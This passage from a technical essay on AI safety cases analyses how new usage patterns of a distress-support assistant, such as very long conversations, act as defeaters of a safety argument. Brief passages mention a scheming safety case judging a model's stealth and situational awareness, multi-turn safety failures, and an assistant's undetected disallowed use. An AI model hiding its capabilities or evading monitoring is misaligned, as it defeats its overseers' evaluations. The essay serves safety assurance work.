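Precision and recall are uncertain too. If precision is between 70% and 90% and recall is between 50% and 70%, the true share could be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.6%. Recall is especially laborious to estimate because someone has to search the unflagged conversations for distress. Low recall would not be unusual. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for extremely violent and sexual fiction, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged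 requests for help with job applications and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Leaving out some customers could make the measured share of distress conversations that run long too high or too low. Suppose the company's analysis excludes business customers, as Anthropic's published figures do, and that these customers account for one in five distress conversations. If none of their conversations ran long, the overall share would fall to 1.6%. If 10% did, perhaps because a counselling service had built the assistant into its website, the share would rise to 3.6%. In both cases, the true volume would be 12,500 distress conversations a month, which breaches U5, the limit on scale.

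A single month is also too short to establish a usage pattern, which by definition recurs. The month might have included a holiday when many people were alone, or a news story that brought in unusual users. The company can check earlier months if it kept the logs. Otherwise it has to wait for more data, while about 200 more people a month have conversations of a kind nobody has tested.

These challenges change the size of the problem but don't eliminate it. For the 200 flagged conversations to fall within U3's average of 2.5 distress conversations a month, at least 198 would have to be false positives, and even then there would be distress conversations the software missed. So the company can record the defeater at once and refine the figure later. The refined figure will matter for judging how much harm long conversations could do. Establishing O isn't enough to sustain the defeater, because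 the company still has to test whether replies get worse as conversations grow longer.

### Recording the defeater on a card

Engineers often record defeaters in a sentence or two, which may mean little to a colleague a year later. To design the standard form they propose in *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, mostly on safety cases but some on AI evaluation and software design, and derived 16 criteria for what a record should contain. They group these under five themes:

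- Provenance (three criteria): how someone discovered the defeater, what event brought it to light, and which version and life-cycle stage of the system it concerns.
- Auditability (two): the contributors' expertise, and a trail of what each contributed or challenged.
- Justification and scope (five): the rationale, the underlying assumptions, the severity and likelihood, the operating context, and the affected component.
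- Mitigation (four): the remedy and its limits, the monitoring and triggers for re-evaluation, the residual risks, and the evidence that the remedy works.
- Dialogue (two): the thread of challenges and replies, and the status of the defeater through successive reviews.

The card turns these criteria into six questions (what, why, who, when, where and how), with a header for identification and status. A card for O might read as follows.

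| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Defeater D1, version 1. Type: evidence validity. Status: open |
| What? | Attacks S1, through U3. Of distress conversations, 2% run past 200 turns, and no test ran past 20. Source: one month of usage logs |
| Why? | The assistant may be more likely to give a seriously harmful reply late in a long conversation. If every such conversation contained one, there would be about 270 a month, against the 20 that H1 allows |
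| Who? | A data analyst and a safety engineer, using software that classifies conversations. No clinician has taken part |
| When? | In service, after release. Frequency beyond the first month unknown |
| Where? | Replies after turn 20, in consumer accounts. Business accounts not examined |
| How? | Count conversations past 20 turns every month. No remedy yet. Residual risk not assessed |

The card is useful here mainly because it makes the company write down what it doesn't know. A one-sentence defeater could easily leave out the missing clinician and the unexamined business accounts. The card also shows the worst case of 270 next to the limit of 20, so a reader can see why the matter is urgent.

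Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the card on two systems. The first is a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that using several sensors made detection more reliable, but when the sensors were poorly calibrated, combining them amplified their errors. In certain light conditions, the drone wavered between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The second is a DNA circuit that has to register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Its timing drifted in laboratory experiments because the engineers had derived their tolerances from idealised conditions. In both cases, filling in the card revealed an implicit assumption in the original argument.

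The examples also show that using a form does not guarantee accuracy. The paper's text labels the challenged drone claim G1.2, but the card labels it C3.2, so a maintainer who relied on the card could look for the defeater in the wrong part of the argument. The card also describes evasive manoeuvres delayed by more than 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second limit, without explaining how the two figures relate.

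Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, but they leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help people other than their inventors. They also warn of "defeater hacking", which means making a safety case look robust by filling it with minor defeaters, or by omitting or misclassifying serious ones. A company could fill in dozens of cards about trivial differences in use without writing one for O.

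### Defeaters written by language models

People overlook objections to their own arguments, so several research groups have asked language models to find them. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half the defeaters human analysts had written, partly matched over a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also proposed five new defeaters that the researchers judged feasible, including the possibility that a drone could drain its battery avoiding birds.

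Many of the 17 defeaters the model missed challenged an assumption that the claim left unstated. For example, one claim about the collider depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output did not include that question. New usage often produces this kind of defeater, because the people who wrote the safety case did not realise they were making an assumption.

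Viger reports on a later system based on GPT-4. Reviewers judged that about 52% of 171 defeaters from the system gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners who tried the system added about 32% of its defeaters to their safety cases. About 30% of the defeaters in that trial came only from the model and about 23% only from the people, which is a good reason to use both. Viger adds that a mistaken defeater creates false doubt, which is safer than false confidence. That is true of each defeater on its own, but the practitioners still had to read and reject about two for every one they kept.

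These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, which was unreliable. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the ratings two reviewers had given the same GPT-4 defeaters. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. When judging whether the defeaters of a cruise-control case gave a good reason, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, about as many as expected by chance.

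Rohlinger and colleagues propose software that automates the rating, and report an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84 out of 1. That score measures agreement with the two reviewers taken together, and it falls to between 0.43 and 0.69 against either reviewer alone. The software is also lenient. On a set of defeaters the reviewers had disagreed about, it gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, while one reviewer gave it in 102 and the other in 125, so a company that used the software to filter defeaters would filter out very few.

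Models also disagree with one another when they review whole safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review four published cases. Agreement between their ratings ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a similar scale. With detailed instructions the reviews were mostly informative, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged an unsupported claim about an infusion pump. But every model sometimes made things up, such as references to nonexistent parts of the argument.

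Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA engineers, surveyed 14 works in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and concluded that none had demonstrated that such tools work. Some studies quizzed models about notation. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions and rated its answers close to fully correct, but Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers to such quizzes are in online manuals. Studies that compared models' defeaters with human ones used small academic examples, which the models may have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman add that checking a model's suggestions is a different task from thinking of objections, and that nobody has measured how well people do this checking. A printed checklist of common defeaters might work as well as a model.

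All these experiments used models far behind those available in late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date. Newer models do not solve the problem of unreliable reviewers, since someone still has to decide which defeaters are good. The experiments also started from the text of a safety case, whereas the company starts from an observation about use and needs to know which premise it threatens. Graydon and Lehman note that some published "defeaters" are really system failures, such as a loss of power. A model given P might well make the same mistake and list ways a message could hurt someone without naming any premise.

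## When new use defeats a premise and when it only adds a hazard

The ways in which a message to a former partner could hurt someone are hazards. Engineers have established methods for listing hazards, such as fault tree analysis, which traces the events that can contribute to one. Gohar and colleagues point out that a defeater instead targets a weakness in the safety argument. The company can meet a new hazard with a new safeguard while its approval stands, but an unresolved defeater leaves the safety case open.

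Four questions help to decide which of the two a usage pattern provides:

1. Does the use fall inside the deployment context that the safety case describes?
2. Which premise does it give a reason to doubt?
3. Supposing the observation is true, can the company still rely on that premise?
4. Does the old evidence still discriminate between a safe system and an unsafe one?

If every premise still holds and the evidence can still distinguish a true safety claim from a false one, the new usage pattern at most adds a hazard. Checking the premises first saves effort, because an engineer can start with the text of the safety case and needs the test records only at the end.

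### Use outside the described context

Suppose a clinic's staff start asking the assistant which callers they should see first. The company's safety case covers conversations with people in distress, and the staff are not in distress. The argument may still be sound, but it doesn't show that this use is safe. The company has to prevent the use or write another argument for it.

The company could abuse this question by responding to O, the observation that 2% of distress conversations run past 200 turns, by narrowing its top claim to conversations of up to 20 turns. O would then fall outside the described context, and every premise would look safe. The 200 conversations would still take place each month, but no safety case would cover them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that established industries maintain a safety case from early development until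 they retire the system. On that view, the description has to match what people do, and a company may narrow it only if it also enforces the new limit.

Even a firm prohibition on certain uses needs checking. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. One defeater they leave open is that disallowed use of the agent might go undetected, and they suggest monitoring as a possible remedy.

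P is the observation that users have the assistant write messages to their former partners. Both O and P fall inside the company's context, because the top claim covers people in distress and doesn't limit how long they talk or what they ask for.

### Finding the premise and testing whether it survives

O bears on S1, the claim that the tests represent deployment, because no test ran past 20 turns. P is harder to place, but it bears on S0, the claim that the hazards behind H1 and H2 are the only ones that matter. A threatening message that frightens its recipient would not count against H1, the limit on seriously harmful replies, because the company's graders marked a test reply as seriously harmful only if it could hurt the user. P is also unrelated to H2, the claim about referring people in danger to human help.

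The same doubt can often attach to more than one part of an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a newly installed light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A critic objects that the light may soon fail. They attach this defeater to the side-claim that only those three parts need to be considered. They add in a footnote that, in a fuller argument, the objection would probably challenge a missing step, because the electrician assumed without saying so that "OK" meant "OK now".

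The assistant's top claim has a similar gap. "Acceptably safe for people in distress" leaves unclear whether harm to anyone else counts, such as harm to a frightened former partner. A board that approved the assistant is unlikely to have meant to exclude such harm, so the company should write the wider meaning into the argument. P then clearly bears on S0.

Although the testers never asked for such messages, P would bear on S1 only if there were a reason to think that the assistant treats its user worse while drafting a message, and nobody has offered one.

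Once the company has found the premise, it should assume the observation is true and ask whether it can still rely on the premise. This keeps the question of whether the figures matter separate from the question of what they show. If S1 would hold even if the 2% figure were confirmed, there is little point in checking the software that produced it.

S1 would fail, because there is credible reason to think that conversation length affects safety. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) report that models that look safe on a single prompt can fail later in a conversation. In *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that handle images as well as text, harmful responses became more common as dialogues lengthened, up to eight turns.

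These experiments don't prove that the assistant fails people in distress. They began with harmful requests, and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* attributes the decline to sustained persistence, not to the number of turns alone. Someone who talks about a divorce for 200 turns may not be pressing for anything harmful. Still, the company can no longer assume that length makes no difference, so it has to treat S1 as a defeated premise until it has investigated.

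### Whether the old evidence still discriminates

Evidence can be accurate and still concern the wrong cases. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engine rather than the fuselage, because planes with heavy engine damage had not returned and nobody had counted their holes.

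Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use this story to separate the measured claim, about damage, from the useful claim, about survival. One of the confirmation measures they recommend comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the same war. For evidence E and claim C, it is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Like the measure used earlier for the assistant's tests, it is positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when it counts against the claim and zero when it makes no difference, but it has no upper limit.

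For short conversations, the company's clean test record is strong evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 over one of 1 in 500. The chance of a clean record was about 55% at the lower rate and 0.25% at the higher rate, so the ratio is about 220 and its base-10 logarithm is about 2.3.

Now let C be the claim that the assistant meets the same limit in conversations of more than 200 turns. Imagine two assistants that both fail in 1 of 5,000 short conversations. One is just as safe in long conversations, while the other fails in 1 of 10. Each has a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 short tests. The ratio of these chances is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the tests cannot distinguish the two assistants, and another 3,000 short tests would not help. An assistant that fails in long conversations may also be slightly worse in short ones, in which case the measure would be a little above zero.

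O also weakens the evidence for H1, which covers conversations of every length, because it adds a way in which H1 could be false, even though the tests have not changed. Before anyone noticed O, the company had considered only an assistant that fails too often everywhere, and the tests had almost ruled that out. It must now also consider an assistant that is safe in short conversations and dangerous in long ones. If these two explanations are equally likely, the chance of a clean test record when H1 is false is about 28%, and the measure drops from 2.3 to 0.3. If the second explanation is nine times as likely as the first, the measure drops to about 0.05.

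These weights are guesses, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that developers can apply such measures informally, without numbers. Under their rule, the useful claim counts as unsupported when the measure is close to zero. H1 therefore loses its support, even though nobody has seen the assistant harm anyone in a long conversation. The top claim rests on H1, so it becomes unsupported too.

A premise can have a low confirmation score from the start. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case used confirmation measures to weigh its evidence. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues report that the test tasks only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment. If a new use is later observed, it can remove little support from such a premise because there was little to begin with.

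### When an added hazard is itself a defeater

P leaves H1 and its evidence intact. The 3,000 tests are as good a guide as before to whether the assistant harms the people who talk to it. P therefore seems only to add a hazard, which would require a third hazard claim about messages to other people but no other change to the argument.

According to S0, the hazards behind H1 and H2 are the only ones that matter, so one more hazard that matters makes S0 false. When an argument includes a side-claim like this, any serious hazard that the developer overlooked is also a defeater. Trivial hazards are the exception, because S0 covers only hazards "that matter", and somebody has to decide which hazards are trivial.

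Completeness claims are also hard to support. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that the developer diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence is stronger for a new pump of a familiar type than for a general assistant. Decades of experience with similar pumps would probably have exposed any hazard the engineers missed, so a clean analysis distinguishes fairly well between a complete list of hazards and an incomplete one. Users of a general assistant, however, invent new purposes after its release. A diligent team could easily have produced the same short list whether or not it was complete, so its diligence counts for little by Good's measure, and discovering P would not show that the team was careless.

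In an extreme example, RobotCorp's draft makes the side-claim that the company has identified all residual risks. The defeater is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate the defeater's severity as high and add that neither more evidence nor better arguments can solve it. That seems right for a claim about all risks, since no study can list the unforeseeable ones, but the company could make a different claim.

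### Claiming to find new hazards in time

The assistant's developer could replace S0 with a claim that it will find any other hazard that matters and deal with it before it causes unacceptable harm. The top claim would still follow, because the new claim would cover unlisted hazards in a different way.

With this wording, P would no longer contradict the claim. Finding P in the monthly reading of 300 conversations would count slightly in the claim's favour, because the process would have worked in that instance. The company could add the hazard, design a safeguard and keep the case closed as long as it acted in time. The claim is also easier to test than completeness, since the company can measure how long it takes to notice a new use and respond.

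One such claim, in Barrett and colleagues' illustrative case on cyber misuse, is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline. It rests on claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency protocol, and on a side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay. A successful test of the protocol supports the claim about following it, but the case includes a defeater for that test, based on evidence that people won't follow the protocol under pressure.

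The problem is subtler in a neighbouring branch of the same case, which relies on evidence that no past attack of a new type caused losses of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. That figure excludes damage before detection, when an attack that nobody notices for months might do most of its harm. The details are invented for illustration, but any claim of this kind could have the same gap.

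The company can estimate how many conversations of a new kind the assistant will have before the use is detected. Its employee reads 3% of distress conversations and must record a doubt when a new kind of use appears twice. If the employee recognises the use every time, the second sighting comes after about 67 such conversations on average, because 3% of 67 is about 2. This number is the same for common and rare uses, but a use that makes up 1% of distress conversations reaches it in about three weeks, while one that makes up 0.1% takes nearly seven months. More conversations follow while the company designs a safeguard.

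"In time" therefore means that the company accepts 67 or more conversations of an unknown kind. That may be reasonable if the worst outcome is an embarrassing message, but not if one of those messages could lead to a killing. Removing a feature also does nothing about output that has already left the system. The RobotCorp study raises the same problem about harmful code in products that the company has already shipped, and a sent message is just as hard to recall.

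Another weakness of the claim is that failures to find hazards leave no record. A company that found five new uses last year and handled each within a week has good evidence about its response, but much weaker evidence about detection, since it cannot count the uses it missed. It could test detection by planting some artificial conversations of an unfamiliar kind among the 300 and counting how many the employee notices.

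There can also be more work than the people doing it can handle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes safety cases that developers update continuously, but it lists an overload of operational evidence and a lack of standards and tools among the obstacles. New hazards could accumulate unreviewed while the case stays formally closed. With a completeness premise, the case at least reopens as soon as someone finds a serious omission.

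The company would probably do best to combine two claims, that no unlisted hazard is catastrophic and that it will find and handle the others within a stated time and number of conversations. The first is still a completeness claim, but a narrower one that experts have a better chance of supporting. A new hazard would then defeat a premise if it were catastrophic or if the company exceeded either limit, and otherwise would only add to the list of hazards.

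### How rare a pattern can be before it stops mattering

Some usage patterns are too rare to threaten a numerical claim. Let b be an upper bound on the failure rate in conversations like those tested, c an upper bound on the failure rate in the new use, and w the share of conversations that belong to the new use. The overall failure rate is then at most

(1 − w)b + wc

The company's limits on use come from this sum, with b = 1/1,000 from the tests and the worst case of c = 1. The total stays within H1's 1/500 as long as w is no more than about 0.1%, so a rarer pattern cannot make H1 false, however badly the assistant handles it.

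The company can also run the calculation the other way, starting from a known share and asking how high the failure rate could be. With w = 2%, H1 survives if long conversations fail no more than 5.1% of the time, or about 1 in 20. That is some 25 times the average rate that H1 permits. If the true share is 2.7%, as the corrected count of long conversations suggested, the figure falls to 3.8%, and at 3.6% it falls to 2.9%. O clearly matters, since the company has no evidence for any of these rates, but the rate it needs to establish is less demanding than 1 in 500. (If b and c are both 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, so a careful company would use stricter ones.)

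The 0.1% threshold applies to all untested patterns together. Two patterns of 0.04% each would stay under it, but a third of the same size would push the total over. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about residual risks. A "minor" risk falls below the threshold for concern on its own, but many of them together might exceed it, and they remark that 10 might be acceptable where 100 would not. The company should therefore keep a running total instead of dismissing each rare pattern separately.

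The threshold also doesn't apply to harms that H1 doesn't count. Messages to former partners might make up 0.05% of distress conversations, but they wouldn't threaten H1 because it concerns harm to users. Whether they threaten S0 depends on how serious the harm could be and how often it happens.

A more troubling objection is that an average can hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose 10 of the month's 10,000 distress conversations are with children, and the assistant gives a seriously harmful reply in every one. If the other 9,990 fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the monthly total is about 20, which is the most H1 allows.

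The risk can also be concentrated in a few people. If the 200 long conversations come from 40 people who have five each, and each conversation independently carries a 5.1% risk of a seriously harmful reply, then each of them has about a 23% chance of getting at least one such reply every month, even though H1 still holds.

The arithmetic is correct, so the fault must be in the claim. A limit on the average was never enough to make the assistant acceptably safe for people in distress, at least if "acceptably" includes some protection for each of them. Concentrated harm is therefore a reason to doubt the step from the hazard claims to the top claim, even when H1 is true. The company could add separate limits for groups it already has reason to worry about, such as children and people who return again and again, and it should not use the 0.1% threshold to dismiss a pattern in these groups. It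 cannot set limits for every group that someone might define, and many would be too small to measure.

### Changes in use and changes in the model

A developer who sees more harmful replies than expected may not know whether people are using the system differently or the system itself has changed. These explanations cast doubt on different premises. If the model has changed, the deployed assistant may not be the one the company tested, which affects the evidence for conversations of every kind. If users have instead started holding conversations longer than the 20 turns tested, much less of the evidence is affected, because the tests still support the claim that the assistant is safe in conversations of up to 20 turns.

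Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why developers have been able to keep the two apart. They usually freeze a model before evaluating and releasing it, so it learns nothing from its users until they train a new version. The article concludes that the evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update, which is true only if "valid" means that the evaluation still describes the same model. O shows how people can use a model outside the test conditions while its parameters stay the same.

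The system around a frozen model can also change. Turning on memory leaves the model's parameters untouched, as the article notes, but gives the model information it lacked in the tests, so the company's limits on use treat memory as a departure from the tests. RobotCorp's draft is stricter about updates. If the company moved to a newer version of the underlying model, the agent could not merge code until someone had revalidated it.

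The company can often tell which kind of change it faces by rerunning the original tests on the assistant now in service. New failures would point to a change in the system. If all 3,000 conversations still pass, harm in deployment more likely comes from people doing something the tests didn't cover. The system and its use may also have changed together. For example, an update that lets the assistant handle longer conversations would probably encourage people to have them.

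Continual learning, in which a model's parameters change as people use it, would remove this distinction. According to the Oxford article, published in January 2026, it had not yet arrived at scale for the most capable models. The article's hypothetical example is a coding assistant whose users occasionally object when it refuses a request. Those who object usually have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. A new habit among users of such a system would first raise doubts about whether the tests represent deployment, and later about whether the company had tested the model people were using.

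## How one defeater affects the top claim

About 2% of distress conversations run past 200 turns, but this observation, O, leaves the company without support for a top claim about all distress conversations. This result follows from a few rules for working out how a contested premise affects the claims above it.

### True, false and unsupported

Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim in an Assurance 2.0 argument one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. An engineer starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards with these rules:

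- An assumption is true, provided the author has marked it as an assumption and justified it.
- Any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A measured claim is true if the evidence is present.
- A useful claim is true if the evidence strongly confirms it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, and unsupported if the evidence makes little difference. If the measured claim or a side-claim is not true, the useful claim is unsupported.
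- In every other block, the parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A refuted defeater has no effect, and neither does one the developer has accepted as a residual risk. Any other defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, however much support that claim has from below.

A defeater may also apply to a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning, and it then affects the claim directly above.

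The last rule is severe because it applies even to a doubt nobody has investigated. It does so because Assurance 2.0 counts every step of the argument as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Reviewers don't mark steps as approved, so a defeater is their only way to register disagreement. If a doubt had no effect until someone proved it, a bad step would still count as sound during the investigation.

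A sustained defeater also makes its target unsupported rather than false, because a good reason to doubt a claim doesn't necessarily contradict it. An engineer therefore has to check the defeater's status, not just the target's, to tell whether the company should keep investigating or start making changes.

### Why a false premise does not make the top claim false

The company's argument has the form "if H1, H2 and S0 are true, the assistant is acceptably safe". Suppose H1 allows a seriously harmful reply in only 1 in 500 distress conversations, and the company learns that the actual rate is 1 in 450. H1 is then false, but the assistant could still be acceptably safe. The company may have chosen a cautious limit, and a different argument might show that 1 in 450 is tolerable too.

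Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. Someone who knows that the street gets wet whenever it rains cannot infer from a dry sky that the street is dry, since a neighbour may have been washing a car. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore don't let falsity pass upwards through an ordinary block. If any premise of the block is false, the parent claim becomes unsupported. (The exception is a parent claim that is equivalent to its subclaims, which the author has to show in a different way.)

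When the top claim is unsupported, the company can no longer show that the assistant is safe, but it has not learned that the assistant is dangerous. How much this matters depends on what the claim is for. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the top claim were "this argument establishes that the system is safe", outsiders would treat "unsupported" much like "false". The same applies to a board that approved the assistant because of the argument. It may still believe that the assistant is safe, but it can no longer give the argument as its reason.

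### Exact and exploratory defeaters

Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they raise a concern about part of the argument without having to contradict it. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to. The exact defeater for H1 would be that the assistant gives a seriously harmful reply in more than 1 of 500 distress conversations.

An exact defeater passes on more information. The claim it targets is false if the defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, and unsupported if the defeater is unsupported. An author can therefore use an exact defeater as a step in the main argument, establishing a claim by refuting its negation. This is how Bloomfield and Rushby accommodate Goodenough and colleagues' eliminative method. If the targeted claim has support of its own, the software ignores that support while the exact defeater is in place. The author has to mark the defeater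 as exact because software cannot reliably tell whether one English sentence negates another.

Marking O's defeater as exact would be an error. Suppose the company investigated and found that long conversations are no more dangerous than short ones. If the defeater were exact, this finding would establish S1, the claim that the tests represent deployment. But users might still be younger than the testers, or ask about medication, and a study of conversation length would not address either possibility. Refuting an exploratory defeater only restores the support S1 had before.

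### Tracing O through the example

In the company's card for O, defeater D1 already challenges S1 on the ground that the assistant "may" be more likely to fail late in a long conversation. That wording is enough to raise a doubt but not to settle it, because it is hard to disprove a claim that something may be true. For the investigation, D1 becomes the claim that the tests do not represent deployment because the assistant *is* more likely to fail in long conversations.

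| Element | Before O | D1 is a doubt | D1 sustained | D1 refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | – | unsupported | true | false |
| Measured claim: no failures in 3,000 tests | true | true | true | true |
| S1: the tests represent deployment | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| H1: at most 1 in 500 | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| H2: referral to human help | true | true | true | true |
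| S0: no other hazards that matter | true | true | true | true |
| Top claim | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| Case | closed | open | open | closed |

While D1 is only a doubt, the measured claim stays true because the 3,000 tests did run without a failure. The inference from that claim to H1 depends on S1, so H1 becomes unsupported. The top claim depends on H1, H2 and S0 together, so it becomes unsupported too, even though D1 does not affect H2 or S0.

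Now suppose the company tests long conversations and finds that the assistant fails in 1 of 50, much more often than in short ones. This sustains D1. Apart from D1 itself, no status changes, but the company knows far more than it did. If all the other conversations resemble the tests, the overall failure rate is at most about

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0014

which is within H1's limit of 0.002. H1 is therefore probably true, and marking it false because D1 was sustained would have been wrong. The old argument for it has failed all the same, and the company has to replace the step through S1 with a calculation from the two rates.

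If the assistant failed in 1 of 5 long conversations, those conversations alone would produce a rate of 0.004, twice the limit. H1 would be false, and the company could record this with an exact defeater. The top claim would still be only unsupported, for the reason given above. But a better-written argument would not fix the problem, and the company would have to change the assistant.

The last column shows the case where long conversations turn out to be as safe as short ones. D1 is then false, every claim regains its earlier status, and the company can keep D1 and the investigation in the file for anyone who later has the same worry. An inconclusive investigation would not restore the claims. If the company tested only 20 long conversations and saw no failures, D1 would stay unsupported, because an assistant that fails in 1 of every 20 long conversations would pass that test more than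 a third of the time.

P, the messages to former partners, makes S0 unsupported and leaves H1 and H2 true, but the top claim ends up with the same status as under O. A reader who looks only at the top claim can't tell which premise has failed or how serious the failure is.

A defeater with several grounds is harder to refute. The objection that the electrician's new light may soon fail has three grounds, since the bulb, the switch or the wiring could wear out. Bloomfield and colleagues suppose that the bulb turns out to be a long-lasting LED. This rules out one ground, but nobody has examined the other two, so the defeater remains unsupported, and so does the top claim. Under their rule for such lists, even ruling out all three would not make the defeater false, because the light might fail in a fourth way. Elsewhere they describe refuting a claim by eliminating every reason for it, but this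 works only with an added premise that the list of reasons is complete. The company would face the same difficulty if it tried to refute D1 by ruling out explanations one by one, for instance that the assistant forgets what the user said early on or gradually adopts the user's mood. It could avoid this difficulty by measuring the failure rate in long conversations.

### What software can work out

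Tracing statuses by hand is easy in a tree with half a dozen claims but not in one with hundreds. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a plugin that translates an Assurance 2.0 argument into a logic program, a set of rules from which a computer derives conclusions. The program can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives, and it shows why it could or could not prove a claim.

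The translation depends on a distinction between two kinds of "not". Many logic programs treat anything they cannot prove as false. If the program handled D1 in that way, a doubt that nobody had investigated would count as false and have no effect. Bloomfield and colleagues' translation therefore uses a stricter "not". In the company's case, the rule for S1 would be roughly

S1 holds if its own support holds and D1 is *provably* false.

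As long as D1 is neither proved nor disproved, the program cannot derive S1, H1 or the top claim.

The software can take account of a claim's meaning only if somebody enters the object, property and environment the claim is about. Murugesan and colleagues have added a language model to suggest these entries, but they describe its support as limited. Their introductory example is an argument that a student called Tim is a safe driver. If Tim's licence comes from a different state from the one he will be driving in, the evidence and the claim concern different environments. An engineer could have used the environment field to record that the company's tests cover conversations of up to 20 turns while H1 covers conversations of any length, which would have made the mismatch visible before release.

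The software also cannot determine whether a defeater is relevant. It treats any defeater, if true, as defeating its target. If an engineer attached to S1 the observation that 2% of users type without capital letters, that observation would open the case just as O does. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that their software did not yet support refuting defeaters, but later that year Bloomfield and Rushby described a plugin that distinguishes refuted defeaters from active ones.

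Statuses also pass only upwards, so the damage can look smaller than it is. Suppose the company accepts that "acceptably safe" has to include harm to people outside the conversation. H1 and H2 remain true, but the company wrote both with a narrower meaning in mind and may need to rewrite much of what lies beneath them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a doubt near the top can call everything below it into question, and they think no calculation can determine which parts need changing.

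### Expert judgement as an alternative to fixed rules

Goal Structuring Notation, another common way to draw safety cases, has no such rules. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) introduces a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for a defeated element. A challenge can point at any element or at the link between two elements, and can itself be challenged. The company could draw an arrow from O to the claim that the tests represent deployment, and add a cross if its experts agreed that the challenge succeeded.

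The notation doesn't determine how a defeater affects claims higher in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues quote the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which says the spread of defeat is "a matter for expert judgement" and that engineers will more likely restructure the argument. The notation also has no equivalent of "unsupported". Until the experts decide, the diagram shows an arrow near the bottom and an unmarked top claim.

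This flexibility has advantages. If O concerned 2 conversations in 10,000 instead of 200, experts could immediately see that H1 would stay within its limit even in the worst case, and they could leave the top claim unchanged. An Assurance 2.0 team would have to write that reasoning down as a refutation before the case could close. But the experts often built the system themselves, and they may find it easy to believe that a problem near the bottom of the case won't affect the top claim. Under fixed rules, they have to show their reasoning so that others can check it.

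Assurance 2.0 still requires judgement. Someone has to decide whether an odd finding in the logs deserves a defeater, and the consequences are then automatic. An engineer who knows that one more doubt will leave the whole case open has a motive to omit it. A company that adopts the strict rules should therefore record the findings it chose not to turn into defeaters and briefly explain each choice.

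### Confidence as a matter of degree

Other researchers object to these all-or-nothing statuses and would prefer a defeater to reduce confidence by an amount that reflects its strength. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for such calculations, in which a defeater lowers confidence in the claim above it. Users write their own formulas for combining confidence, and the software checks those formulas against 12 rules for how defeaters should behave. With this approach, O might slightly reduce confidence in the top claim, and the company could decide whether the reduction was tolerable.

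Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate confidence, by either of two methods. Suppose a claim depends on several components, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the probabilities that each is true. The product method multiplies them:

confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each component's doubt from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

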